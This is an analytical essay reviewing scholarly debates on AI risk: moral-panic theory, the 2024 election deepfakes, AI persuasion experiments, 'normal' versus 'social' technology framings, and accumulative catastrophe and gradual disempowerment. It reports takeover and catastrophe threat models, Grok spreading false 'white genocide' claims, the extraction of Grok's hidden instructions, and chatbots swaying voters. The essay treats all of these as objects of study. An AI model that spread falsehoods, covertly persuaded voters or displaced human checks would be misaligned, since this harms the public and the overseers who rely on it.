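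Blake Richards and colleagues dismissed the threat of superintelligence in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine. They argued that species have died out because others competed with them for resources, hunted them or changed their environment, and saw no likely way for AI to do any of this to humanity on its own. AI also depends on people to run power stations and make chips. These are good reasons to doubt that present systems could cause sudden extinction. They apply less to a system that could pay or persuade people to act for it, or one that arrived after robots had taken over much of the physical work.

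The comparison with satanic abuse is also limited. Investigators could look for the cults and fail to find them, which was evidence against the fear. Both sides of the AI debate expect that the feared machine does not exist yet, so its absence today does not show which side is right.

### Panic that helps the industry

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, direct the charge at the AI industry. They observe that the main warnings of AI catastrophe come from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it, whereas in Cohen's cases respectable people condemned a group of outsiders. They regard these warnings as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. The warnings may also help large companies get special rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

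This has a precedent, although they present it as a break with earlier panics. Garland describes how the producers of Acid House records tried to provoke a panic about Ecstasy at raves, because outrage gave them free publicity.

The more original part of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is about the word "AI", which can refer to a method, a single program, a whole industry or a machine that may never exist. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the programs most useful for climate work are mostly small predictive ones, while the new data centres mainly serve large language models, which need far more energy and have shown little use for climate work. Huang's advice sounds reasonable only because "AI" refers to both kinds of program.

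Protesters make the same mistake when their posters mix killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix share many of the protesters' grievances, but they fear that protesting against "AI" as one thing supports the companies' picture of a single, autonomous force. They also fear that it makes it easier to forget that specific people decided to build and use each system.

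Some of Luccioni and LaCroix's own evidence counts against their argument. They report that San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, partly because citizens opposed it. Companies that need data centres can hardly welcome this, even if the protesters use language similar to theirs. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that policy for "AI" must fail if the term does not refer to a single class of technologies. Yet they say the European Union's AI Act led OpenAI and Anthropic to watermark AI-generated content, so a legislature can evidently write a workable rule about one use of AI without settling what AI is.

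### The five criteria applied to AI

Concern is the easiest criterion to establish. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2025, 50 per cent were more concerned and 10 per cent more excited. Luccioni and LaCroix also cite recent polls in which most Americans opposed building more data centres.

There is also plenty of hostility, but much of it is aimed at organisations involved in AI. Activists have thrown balloons full of acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Folk devils are usually too weak to answer back, whereas AI companies have lawyers and lobbyists. People suspected of using AI fit the role better. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, writers have lost book deals and even jobs over such suspicions, and Black and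 other nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately. Some AI-text detectors are biased against non-native speakers. A novelist who loses a contract over a false accusation is in much the same position as a teenager whom newspapers mistook for a hooligan in 1964.

Consensus is harder to find. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, which is rare for a political issue in the United States. But in another Pew survey published that year, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Hall and colleagues described moral panics in which the authorities all spoke alike, but the authorities disagree about AI. Garland thinks united reactions have become rarer in general as the media have multiplied, so many disputes now look more like culture wars than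 moral panics.

Pew's figures also provide a test of volatility. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Concern rose as suddenly as the theory requires, but the fall it also predicts had not happened by 2025.

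One may also doubt whether all this fear is moral in the relevant sense. Garland distinguishes anxious disapproval of conduct that threatens a group's moral code from fear of material hazards, such as a nuclear disaster or global warming. Fear of extinction resembles fear of nuclear war more than it resembles outrage at mods and rockers. Contempt for a student who lets a chatbot write an essay is closer to a moral panic. (Garland warns against drawing the line too sharply, because fears about health often end in judgments about how people live.)

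The charge depends mostly on the remaining criterion, disproportion. For one fear about AI there was a date by which people could check.

### The 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. In an Elon University poll that spring, 78 per cent of American adults expected abuse of AI to affect the outcome of the presidential election. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January, voters had already received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November.

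Biden won that primary anyway, and most of the later evidence was undramatic. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation in the British general election campaign and 11 in the European and French campaigns combined, but no sign that they had changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found that half the cases on a list compiled by the magazine WIRED involved no intention to deceive. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. The other half were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections.

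These findings are not conclusive. A list of known fakes omits any that nobody recognised, and Meta was reporting on itself. A small effect is also hard to detect among everything else that influences an election. Precautions may also have helped. The US Federal Communications Commission declared AI voices in automated calls illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the presidential election. But other companies' tools produced such images freely, and no wave of successful fakes followed. People who predicted that AI falsehoods would decide the elections were very probably wrong.

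The alarm may also have done harm itself. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-generated. Such a claim is easier to believe after months of warnings that no picture can be trusted.

Sceptics used to have a strong general argument that political persuasion hardly works. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose. Newer experiments, which test conversation instead of fake pictures, suggest that chatbots do better. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 election. The version that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four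 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important because participants can move a few points on a scale without giving anything up. Still, getting someone to donate is different from changing their vote, and people in an experiment have already agreed to take part, while most voters would not agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

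The effect of such a chatbot therefore depends largely on how many people it could reach. Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by about 120,000 votes out of seven million, so about 60,000 people would have had to change sides to produce a tie. If one conversation in 50 changed a vote, that would take three million conversations, one each with more than two-fifths of the state's voters. No campaign website could expect that many visitors, but an assistant that millions of people already use every day might reach them if its owner, or someone who had tampered with it, wanted to influence the result.

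The experiments therefore do not show that the forecast about 2024 was right, but they weaken the inference that later elections will see as little disruption from AI. They also suggest that the forecasters may have focused on the wrong risk, since a chatbot can persuade people without forging anything.

### Disproportion and the size of the harm

Researchers could compare the predictions with what happened in the elections. For many other fears about AI, nobody has an independent estimate of the harm, so nobody can show that the reaction is out of proportion to it.

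If a government spent a billion dollars on preventing an AI catastrophe, two people could agree about every detail of its reaction and still disagree about whether it was a panic. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would find the sum absurdly small, while someone who put it at one in a million would see hysteria. Calling the spending a panic assumes something like the lower estimate, so it cannot also be evidence for that estimate. This is the main objection to using moral-panic theory against fears of superintelligence, and it applies equally to fears about AI in offices and courts wherever nobody has counted the AI's errors.

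The difficulty exists even for harms that the police record. Garland calls the alarm over a series of fatal shootings in London in early 2007 a classic moral panic, and notes that police figures showed murder and gun crime falling. In a footnote he adds that the murder rate had fallen in the latest year but risen over two decades. Whether the public overreacted therefore depends partly on the period chosen.

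A panic and a real danger can also exist together. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were vastly overblown when he set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine. Garland, drawing on Cohen's later work, contrasts panic with denial, the failure to react to something that deserves a reaction. Anyone who studies only panics will miss cases of denial.

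Motives do not settle whether the fear is justified either. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Andreessen himself says that it is not enough to impugn people's motives, and that principle applies to him too, since his firm profits if governments leave AI alone. A speaker's interests are a reason to give less weight to claims that outsiders cannot check, but not a reason to ignore an argument that anyone can examine. Profit is also a poor explanation for some people's warnings, such as those of Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out.

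Critics can still show that particular statements are false or inflated. Erich Goode, in a later article defending the concept of moral panic, describes the LSD scare as a mixture of stereotypes, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. Critics can check such claims one by one without knowing how much harm the drug did overall. Similarly, the headline about Nevada's "AI overlord" misdescribes a drafting tool, whatever the tool's error rate.

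### What past panics can teach

Whether a long record of false alarms is a good reason to doubt the latest one depends on how the record was compiled. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about technology. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. One candidate is Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, who warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public and that almost everyone would be using it before the government recognised the danger.

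Andreessen's claim that every important technology sparks a panic further weakens the inference. Suppose 20 technologies each set off a panic and five of them went on to do serious harm. Someone who knows only that a new technology has set off a panic should put the chance of serious harm at five in 20, the same as before they heard about the panic, because a panic that follows every important technology is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

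The history does justify caution in two respects. Public alarm is poor evidence that a danger is real, so people who fear AI cannot support their case by pointing out how many others share their fear. Laws made during a panic can also long outlast it. Garland's example is American drug scares, which helped drive the growth of mass imprisonment.

But waiting is also risky. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that control is difficult, expensive and slow. She infers that decisions about new technologies may have to be gambles, because good evidence will often arrive too late. Leaded petrol had been on sale for only two years when Henderson gave his warning, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

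## The case that AI harms society as an ordinary or social technology

Two groups of researchers think AI can do serious harm as an ordinary product, as leaded petrol did, whether or not it ever becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, meaning a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects depend on slow adoption and remain open to human control. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a social technology, a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies before it.

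### From a method to its use

Narayanan and Kapoor also base their account of harm on their distinction between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. The last stage, diffusion, is the spread of the technology into use across organisations.

The economic historian Paul David found that electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

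A method can also fail when it is turned into a product. Epic, a software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. Prescriptions correlate with sepsis in past records because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics. But they are worthless as an early warning, since a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection.

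For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam results as a guide to social effects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while much of a lawyer's work is tasks such as preparing filings, where good lawyers disagree about strategy and nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish giving people access to a product from getting them to use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. This weakens their case a little, because it shows that a developer can remove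 some obstacles to adoption with an update, even if others take decades to remove.

Harm also depends on how AI is used. A fraudster who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a language model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same requests every day. The fraud lies in how the fraudster combines the results, which the model cannot detect, so a good filter on the employer's email may offer more protection than a rule inside the model.

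Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They infer that employers, hospitals and regulators have many chances to influence the outcome. Their argument holds only if a system stays harmless until somebody deploys it. A system with internet access could do damage while its developers were still training or testing it.

### Systemic risks

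Narayanan and Kapoor list several systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that go beyond any one AI system. These include entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and growing inequality. They also list concentrated power, lower social trust, polluted information, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and stronger authoritarian governments.

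None of these harms requires AI with goals of its own. If an employer uses AI to watch its staff and cut their pay, the AI is already doing what the employer wants, so making it more obedient would not help the staff. That is one reason these risks matter more if AI is a normal technology. The other is that a machine takeover becomes much less likely, which leaves harms of this kind as the main danger. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it crowded people into cities where many worked in harsh conditions. They doubt that such harms would threaten human survival, whereas the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes ends in collapse.

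Customers and regulators can correct some harms from a normal technology fairly well. When a self-driving car hits someone, people quickly learn which company built it. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies have faced much less of this pressure. Their recommendation algorithms may have contributed to many social ills, but researchers still disagree about how much, so neither customers nor regulators know whom to punish for what. Most of the systemic risks on the list resemble the harms of social media more than a car crash.

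Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic takeover a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have yet to happen, so better measurements would not settle it.

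The distinction is a good reason to fund research, but a weaker reason to rank AI takeover below other risks. Anyone who had to decide what to do about the asteroid YR4 before the new measurements still faced a 2 per cent chance of an impact.

### Wheat in Chicago

Farrell and Shalizi start with what AI models have in common with older institutions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in the journal Science, they and two co-authors, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, argued that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. A large model lets people use information that others have produced, as a library does, and reorganises that information, as a market does. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers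 whose ratings helped to train the model.

All these systems depend on coarse-graining, which represents something complex in less detail so that people can manage it. Prices are a familiar example. A baker who knows the price of flour can plan next week's baking without knowing about the drought or dock strike that raised it.

Farrell and Shalizi's best example comes from *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon's book about nineteenth-century Chicago. To create a national market in grain, traders sorted it into a few broad grades, so that a distant buyer could order a grade without inspecting the crop. This helped everyone who traded honestly, but it helped farmers less than it helped the owners of grain elevators, who bought the farmers' grain and stored it in these huge warehouses.

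Suppose, for example, that wheat must score 80 out of 100 to count as top grade, which sells for $1.00 a bushel, and that the grade below sells for 90 cents. One farmer delivers 1,000 bushels that score 90 and receives $1,000. Another delivers 1,000 bushels that score 70 and receives $900. The elevator owner mixes the two lots, which together score 80, and sells all 2,000 bushels as top grade for $2,000. Wheat that scores 90 sells for the same price as wheat that scores 80, so the first farmer earned nothing extra for growing better wheat, while the owner made $100 by mixing the lots.

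Farmers felt someone was robbing them but struggled to organise against a system that looked like a technical standard. Farrell and Shalizi therefore want researchers to ask what information any such system loses and who gains power from the loss.

### What language models lose

A language model is also a coarse-graining of an enormous quantity of text. Developers train these models to do well on average, which can mean doing worse in rare situations. Suppose an organisation has 900 ordinary cases and 100 unusual ones. A model that gets 98 per cent of the ordinary cases and half of the unusual ones right makes 68 mistakes. A model that gets 94 per cent of the ordinary cases and 80 per cent of the unusual ones right makes 74. The first model is better on average, but it fails people with unusual cases two and a half times as often. Developers could give rare cases more weight, but they would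 first have to identify them, and a model may give no sign that a case is beyond its abilities.

The political scientist Daniel Berliner found a similar weakness in public consultations. Language models are good at sorting thousands of comments into common themes but poor at noticing the one comment that describes a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the most valuable thing a consultation produces.

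The question about power is harder to answer for language models than for wheat. A farmer could read the grading rules, but even a model's developers often cannot tell which details it discards. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to sense that AI is working against them without being able to explain how. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because someone with a vague grievance may have been harmed by something other than AI.

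The powerful can also suffer from what a coarse-graining leaves out. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. The banks paid little attention to the housing market, where instability built up and led to the financial crisis of 2008.

### Why AI cannot simply replace a bureaucracy

Some people expect AI to replace most officials. In 2025 Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier described how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, might do this. They imagined one vast system carrying out a government's tasks quickly and without emotion, but accepted that it could be hard to understand and could reduce individual freedom. Such ideas have influenced real decisions. After the 2024 election, Farrell or Shalizi (they do not say which) asked someone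 close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal administration, whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

Farrell and Shalizi object that this picture treats a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out orders, when much of officials' work is choosing between conflicting aims. Their example comes from Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also studied how organisations make decisions. The Work Projects Administration, which gave jobs to unemployed Americans during the Depression, was supposed both to help people immediately and to revive the wider economy.

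Suppose the agency could afford only one of two projects. A park would employ 1,000 people and bring industry $1 million in orders, while a dam would employ 400 people and bring $3 million. If each million dollars in orders is worth as much as 200 jobs, the park scores higher, by 1,200 points to 1,000. If it is worth as much as 400 jobs, the dam scores higher, by 1,600 to 1,400. An economist might estimate how many jobs the orders would eventually create, but nobody can calculate how much a job next year should count against a meal this week, because people disagree about what matters. Someone has to make that political choice before a computer can maximise the score.

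Choices like this come up at every level of an organisation, and officials revise their goals as they learn what is possible. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that orders from the top might account for only a small part of an organisation's coordination, and that most of it came from people adjusting to one another.

Even when leaders have a single measure, their subordinates learn to manipulate it. Chinese leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and some officials responded by falsifying the growth figures. Earlier, under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. If leaders relied on a language model's reports instead, officials could tailor the documents that the model reads.

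Farrell and Shalizi do expect AI to improve some bureaucratic work. The branches of the American armed forces use such different terms that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise them, and a language model could translate between branches easily. (A smooth translation might also hide real differences in how the navy and the air force operate.)

Farrell and Shalizi's argument about conflicting aims would hold despite almost any improvement in AI, because choosing between those aims is a political decision, however capable the AI is. But the argument does not show that human officials choose better than a machine would, and a government could still let a machine choose. Their guess, which they call hesitant, is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

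### Where the two views part

Farrell and colleagues expect AI's effects to differ markedly from those of steam or electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with. Electric motors changed what factories could produce, whereas a language model changes what people know about one another, as a census or a grading scheme does. Effects on trust and power are therefore part of how such technologies work.

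Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what AI's social consequences might be. They partly agree, and in their guide they call the social effects of even present-day AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess". They point out that the 2021 forecasts by Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027*, were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

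Farrell believes that the social sciences can do better, because they grew out of attempts to understand markets, states and industrial cities. But he thinks they are far from ready, and he and Shalizi decline to make strong predictions about AI. Their approach has so far produced better questions than Narayanan and Kapoor's, but not many more answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from Farrell on why adoption is slow. They emphasise the time that learning and reorganisation take, while Farrell thinks it is slow largely because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Training will help if workers resist a new system because they do not understand it, but if they resist because they understand that they will lose their jobs, faster adoption just means they lost the fight.

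### The word "normal"

Several critics accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but object to the word "normal" in the name they gave it. Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of media and technology, wrote in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) that the word implies machines that behave in ways people already understand. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions on all sorts of subjects with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it said were its hidden instructions, which told it to accept the story as real. Zuckerman thought an engineer might have applied an instruction too widely, or Grok might have made up the instructions it showed Tufekci.

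If an engineer's mistake were the cause, this would be an ordinary accident with a strange symptom. An invented explanation would better support Zuckerman's point, because an investigator could then learn little by questioning a faulty machine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that chatbots are predictable, and they mention a Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically because its developers had apparently never expected long conversations. They see such failures as engineering problems that testing and monitoring can reduce.

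The computer scientist Ben Recht, whom Farrell quotes, rejects both "normal technology" and "snake oil", the phrase in the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book. He calls them ridiculous extremes that ignore how complex and weird computing is. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) also draws attention to the rhetorical effect of changing the name from "snake oil" to "normal technology", since a school can more easily reject a technology called snake oil than one that everyone has agreed to call normal.

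Other readers find the word "normal" too modest. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, said that a change on the scale of electricity still felt pretty abnormal to him. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* makes a similar objection about the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which AI would be close to AGI.

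Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that the word "normal" is not ideal. They wrote in 2025 that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that he did not mean AI was like a hammer or a toothbrush, and compared it with the Industrial Revolution. Given that explanation, the dispute is mostly about emphasis, though readers who know only the title may still misunderstand the argument.

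### If the limits keep shrinking

A more serious objection is that both views may depend on weaknesses that AI is losing. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the central question is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. He thinks no task is safe, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings.

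Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never relied on a ceiling on capabilities. In their guide, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the theory. This is a fair answer about factories and hospitals. It also makes the theory hard to refute, and they describe their central claim as very weak and almost tautological.

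Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are easier to test. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was far better than professional canvassers at raising donations. This does not refute the prediction about persuasion as worded, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such evidence on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly. But so large a gap is hard to reconcile with their reason for the prediction, which was that trained people were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve.

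Their work on agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using other software, depends more openly on present weaknesses. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. If an agent always fails the same 10 tasks out of 100, a company can give those tasks to people. An agent that fails any task one time in ten is equally accurate, but the company has to check everything it does. If agents became reliable, this obstacle to adoption would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". It rests on two case studies, and the word "yet" allows that agents may later be able to do such research.

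Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In their guide, they say that their theory covers even AI that improves itself, because the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this and that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

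### Attackers and agents

Another critic agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on the economy so far looked normal, but he argued that models acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly, in areas such as hacking and biology, and that governments might have to restrict what companies release. In May 2026 they replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that extraordinary intervention has serious downsides of its own and that society can become more resilient without it.

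The critic's position is consistent. A criminal who uses AI to break into a computer doesn't have to retrain staff, wait for new regulations or win patients' trust, but the target may be a hospital that takes years to replace its software. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related argument that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about defence, since they want defenders to have powerful AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. They disagree with the post about whether controlling AI will require technical breakthroughs.

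Agents pose a different problem for Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of AI with a library. Unlike a library, an agent can act for hours without instructions, for example by ordering books or sending emails. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents with an understanding of truth. They accepted that some future system might have the abilities of an intelligent agent, because human brains do. Companies have since connected large models to tools and given them long tasks, so the comparison with a library describes less and less of what AI does, whether or not such systems understand anything.

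The comparison with a bureaucracy is stronger. Bureaucracies also pursue aims for years, and people can fear what a tax office might do without believing it has a mind. But a bureaucracy acts through people. An official who receives an unlawful order can refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist. If an AI agent carries out the order instead, the government no longer needs that official's cooperation.

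## The case that gradual harm can end in catastrophe

A government that no longer needs its officials' cooperation has lost a check on its power. Some researchers think that losses of this kind could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. They do not assume an intelligence explosion or a machine that turns on people. If they are right, the social and existential risks of AI cannot be neatly separated, because ordinary social harms could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

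The argument has two main versions. One is Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up to a collapse. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose their influence over all three. That could happen without a collapse, while society still ran smoothly and grew richer.

### From small failures to collapse

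In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. An analyst traces a disturbance through the connections between the parts. Some disturbances die out. Others grow as they spread, as when one power station's failure overloads its neighbours, and a few push the whole system past a threshold into a different state.

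She describes two ways a disturbance from AI could grow. One system may build on another's faulty output, so that the error gets larger at each step, or the effects may feed back to where they began and start the process again. In one of her examples of such a loop, a government increases surveillance of its citizens, they resist, and it responds by increasing surveillance further.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence causes the damage. It can reach almost every part of the world's infrastructure, and each resource it acquires makes it harder to stop. An accumulative catastrophe starts in many places, as ordinary AI systems disrupt the economy, politics and the armed forces, and damage in one area weakens the others. None of these systems needs an aim of its own, so the argument does not depend on instrumental convergence.

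Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. In it, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

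The scenario shows well how one harm makes another worse, since a blackout is much more dangerous in a country where nobody believes official announcements. But Kasirzadeh also claims that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, whereas the scenario's blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the collapse results from the years of erosion and how much from the attack.

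### An illustrative calculation

In a simple example with invented numbers, a society starts with 100 points of resilience, which measure how large a shock it can absorb. Each year it loses 8 points to disruptions and recovers 5 through repairs such as new laws and retraining, a net loss of 3. It collapses if a shock exceeds its remaining resilience.

After 18 years the society has 46 points and would survive a shock of 45. After 19 years it has 43, and the same shock would destroy it, even though the disruptions in year 19 are no larger than they were in year one. Anyone who investigated only the final year would see a shock that the society could have survived a year earlier.

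The result is very sensitive to the rate of recovery:

| Points recovered each year | First year in which a shock of 45 causes collapse |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 6 | 28 |
| 7 | 56 |
| 8 | never |

When recovery matches the loss, resilience stays at 100 and the society never collapses. But Kasirzadeh expects a society to become less able to correct itself as damage builds up. If the society recovers 5 per cent of its remaining resilience each year rather than a fixed 5 points, the shock becomes fatal in year 14 instead of year 19.

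The accumulative hypothesis depends on how fast harm builds up, how fast societies repair it and how much of it they can withstand. Kasirzadeh does not estimate any of these. She leaves evaluating critical thresholds to other work, draws her curve of rising risk on a time axis without units, and calls for computer simulations. Davidson and Houlden's range for the ratio that governs an intelligence explosion is very wide, but they could at least start from a measurement. Kasirzadeh writes that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This is a fair reply to people who ignore it, but it does not show that either hypothesis is likely.

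She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, because the same connections helped to distribute vaccines and most economies recovered within a few years.

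### If AI stopped improving

Even without numbers, the distinction changes what would count as safety. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive AI, any one of which is enough in their model. Technical limits might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or people might ban it. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might be compatible with our survival, or people might be able to detect and disable every dangerous system.

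Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, disagrees in her commentary *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She argues that technical limits would not remove accumulative risk, because even AI of limited ability could make banks, governments and armies fragile if they all relied on it without suitable safeguards.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has an even chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then one in 16, or about 6 per cent. Technical limits hold in half of possible futures, which the model treats as safe. If accumulative harm destroyed humanity in a tenth of those futures, the total risk would be about 11 per cent. The correction could therefore be large, but nobody knows whether a tenth is close to the right figure.

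Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would give enough warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risk, but points out that a system growing more fragile may have no accidents until it is close to its limit. For example, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no early failures to prompt stricter rules.

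She suggests a remedy modelled on the stress tests that central banks now use to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test for a whole society could show whether it had 46 points of resilience or 43 before a shock of 45 arrived, but she acknowledges that much work remains before anyone could run one. The 2008 crisis also illustrates hidden fragility better than permanent ruin, since governments rescued the banks and the world economy recovered.

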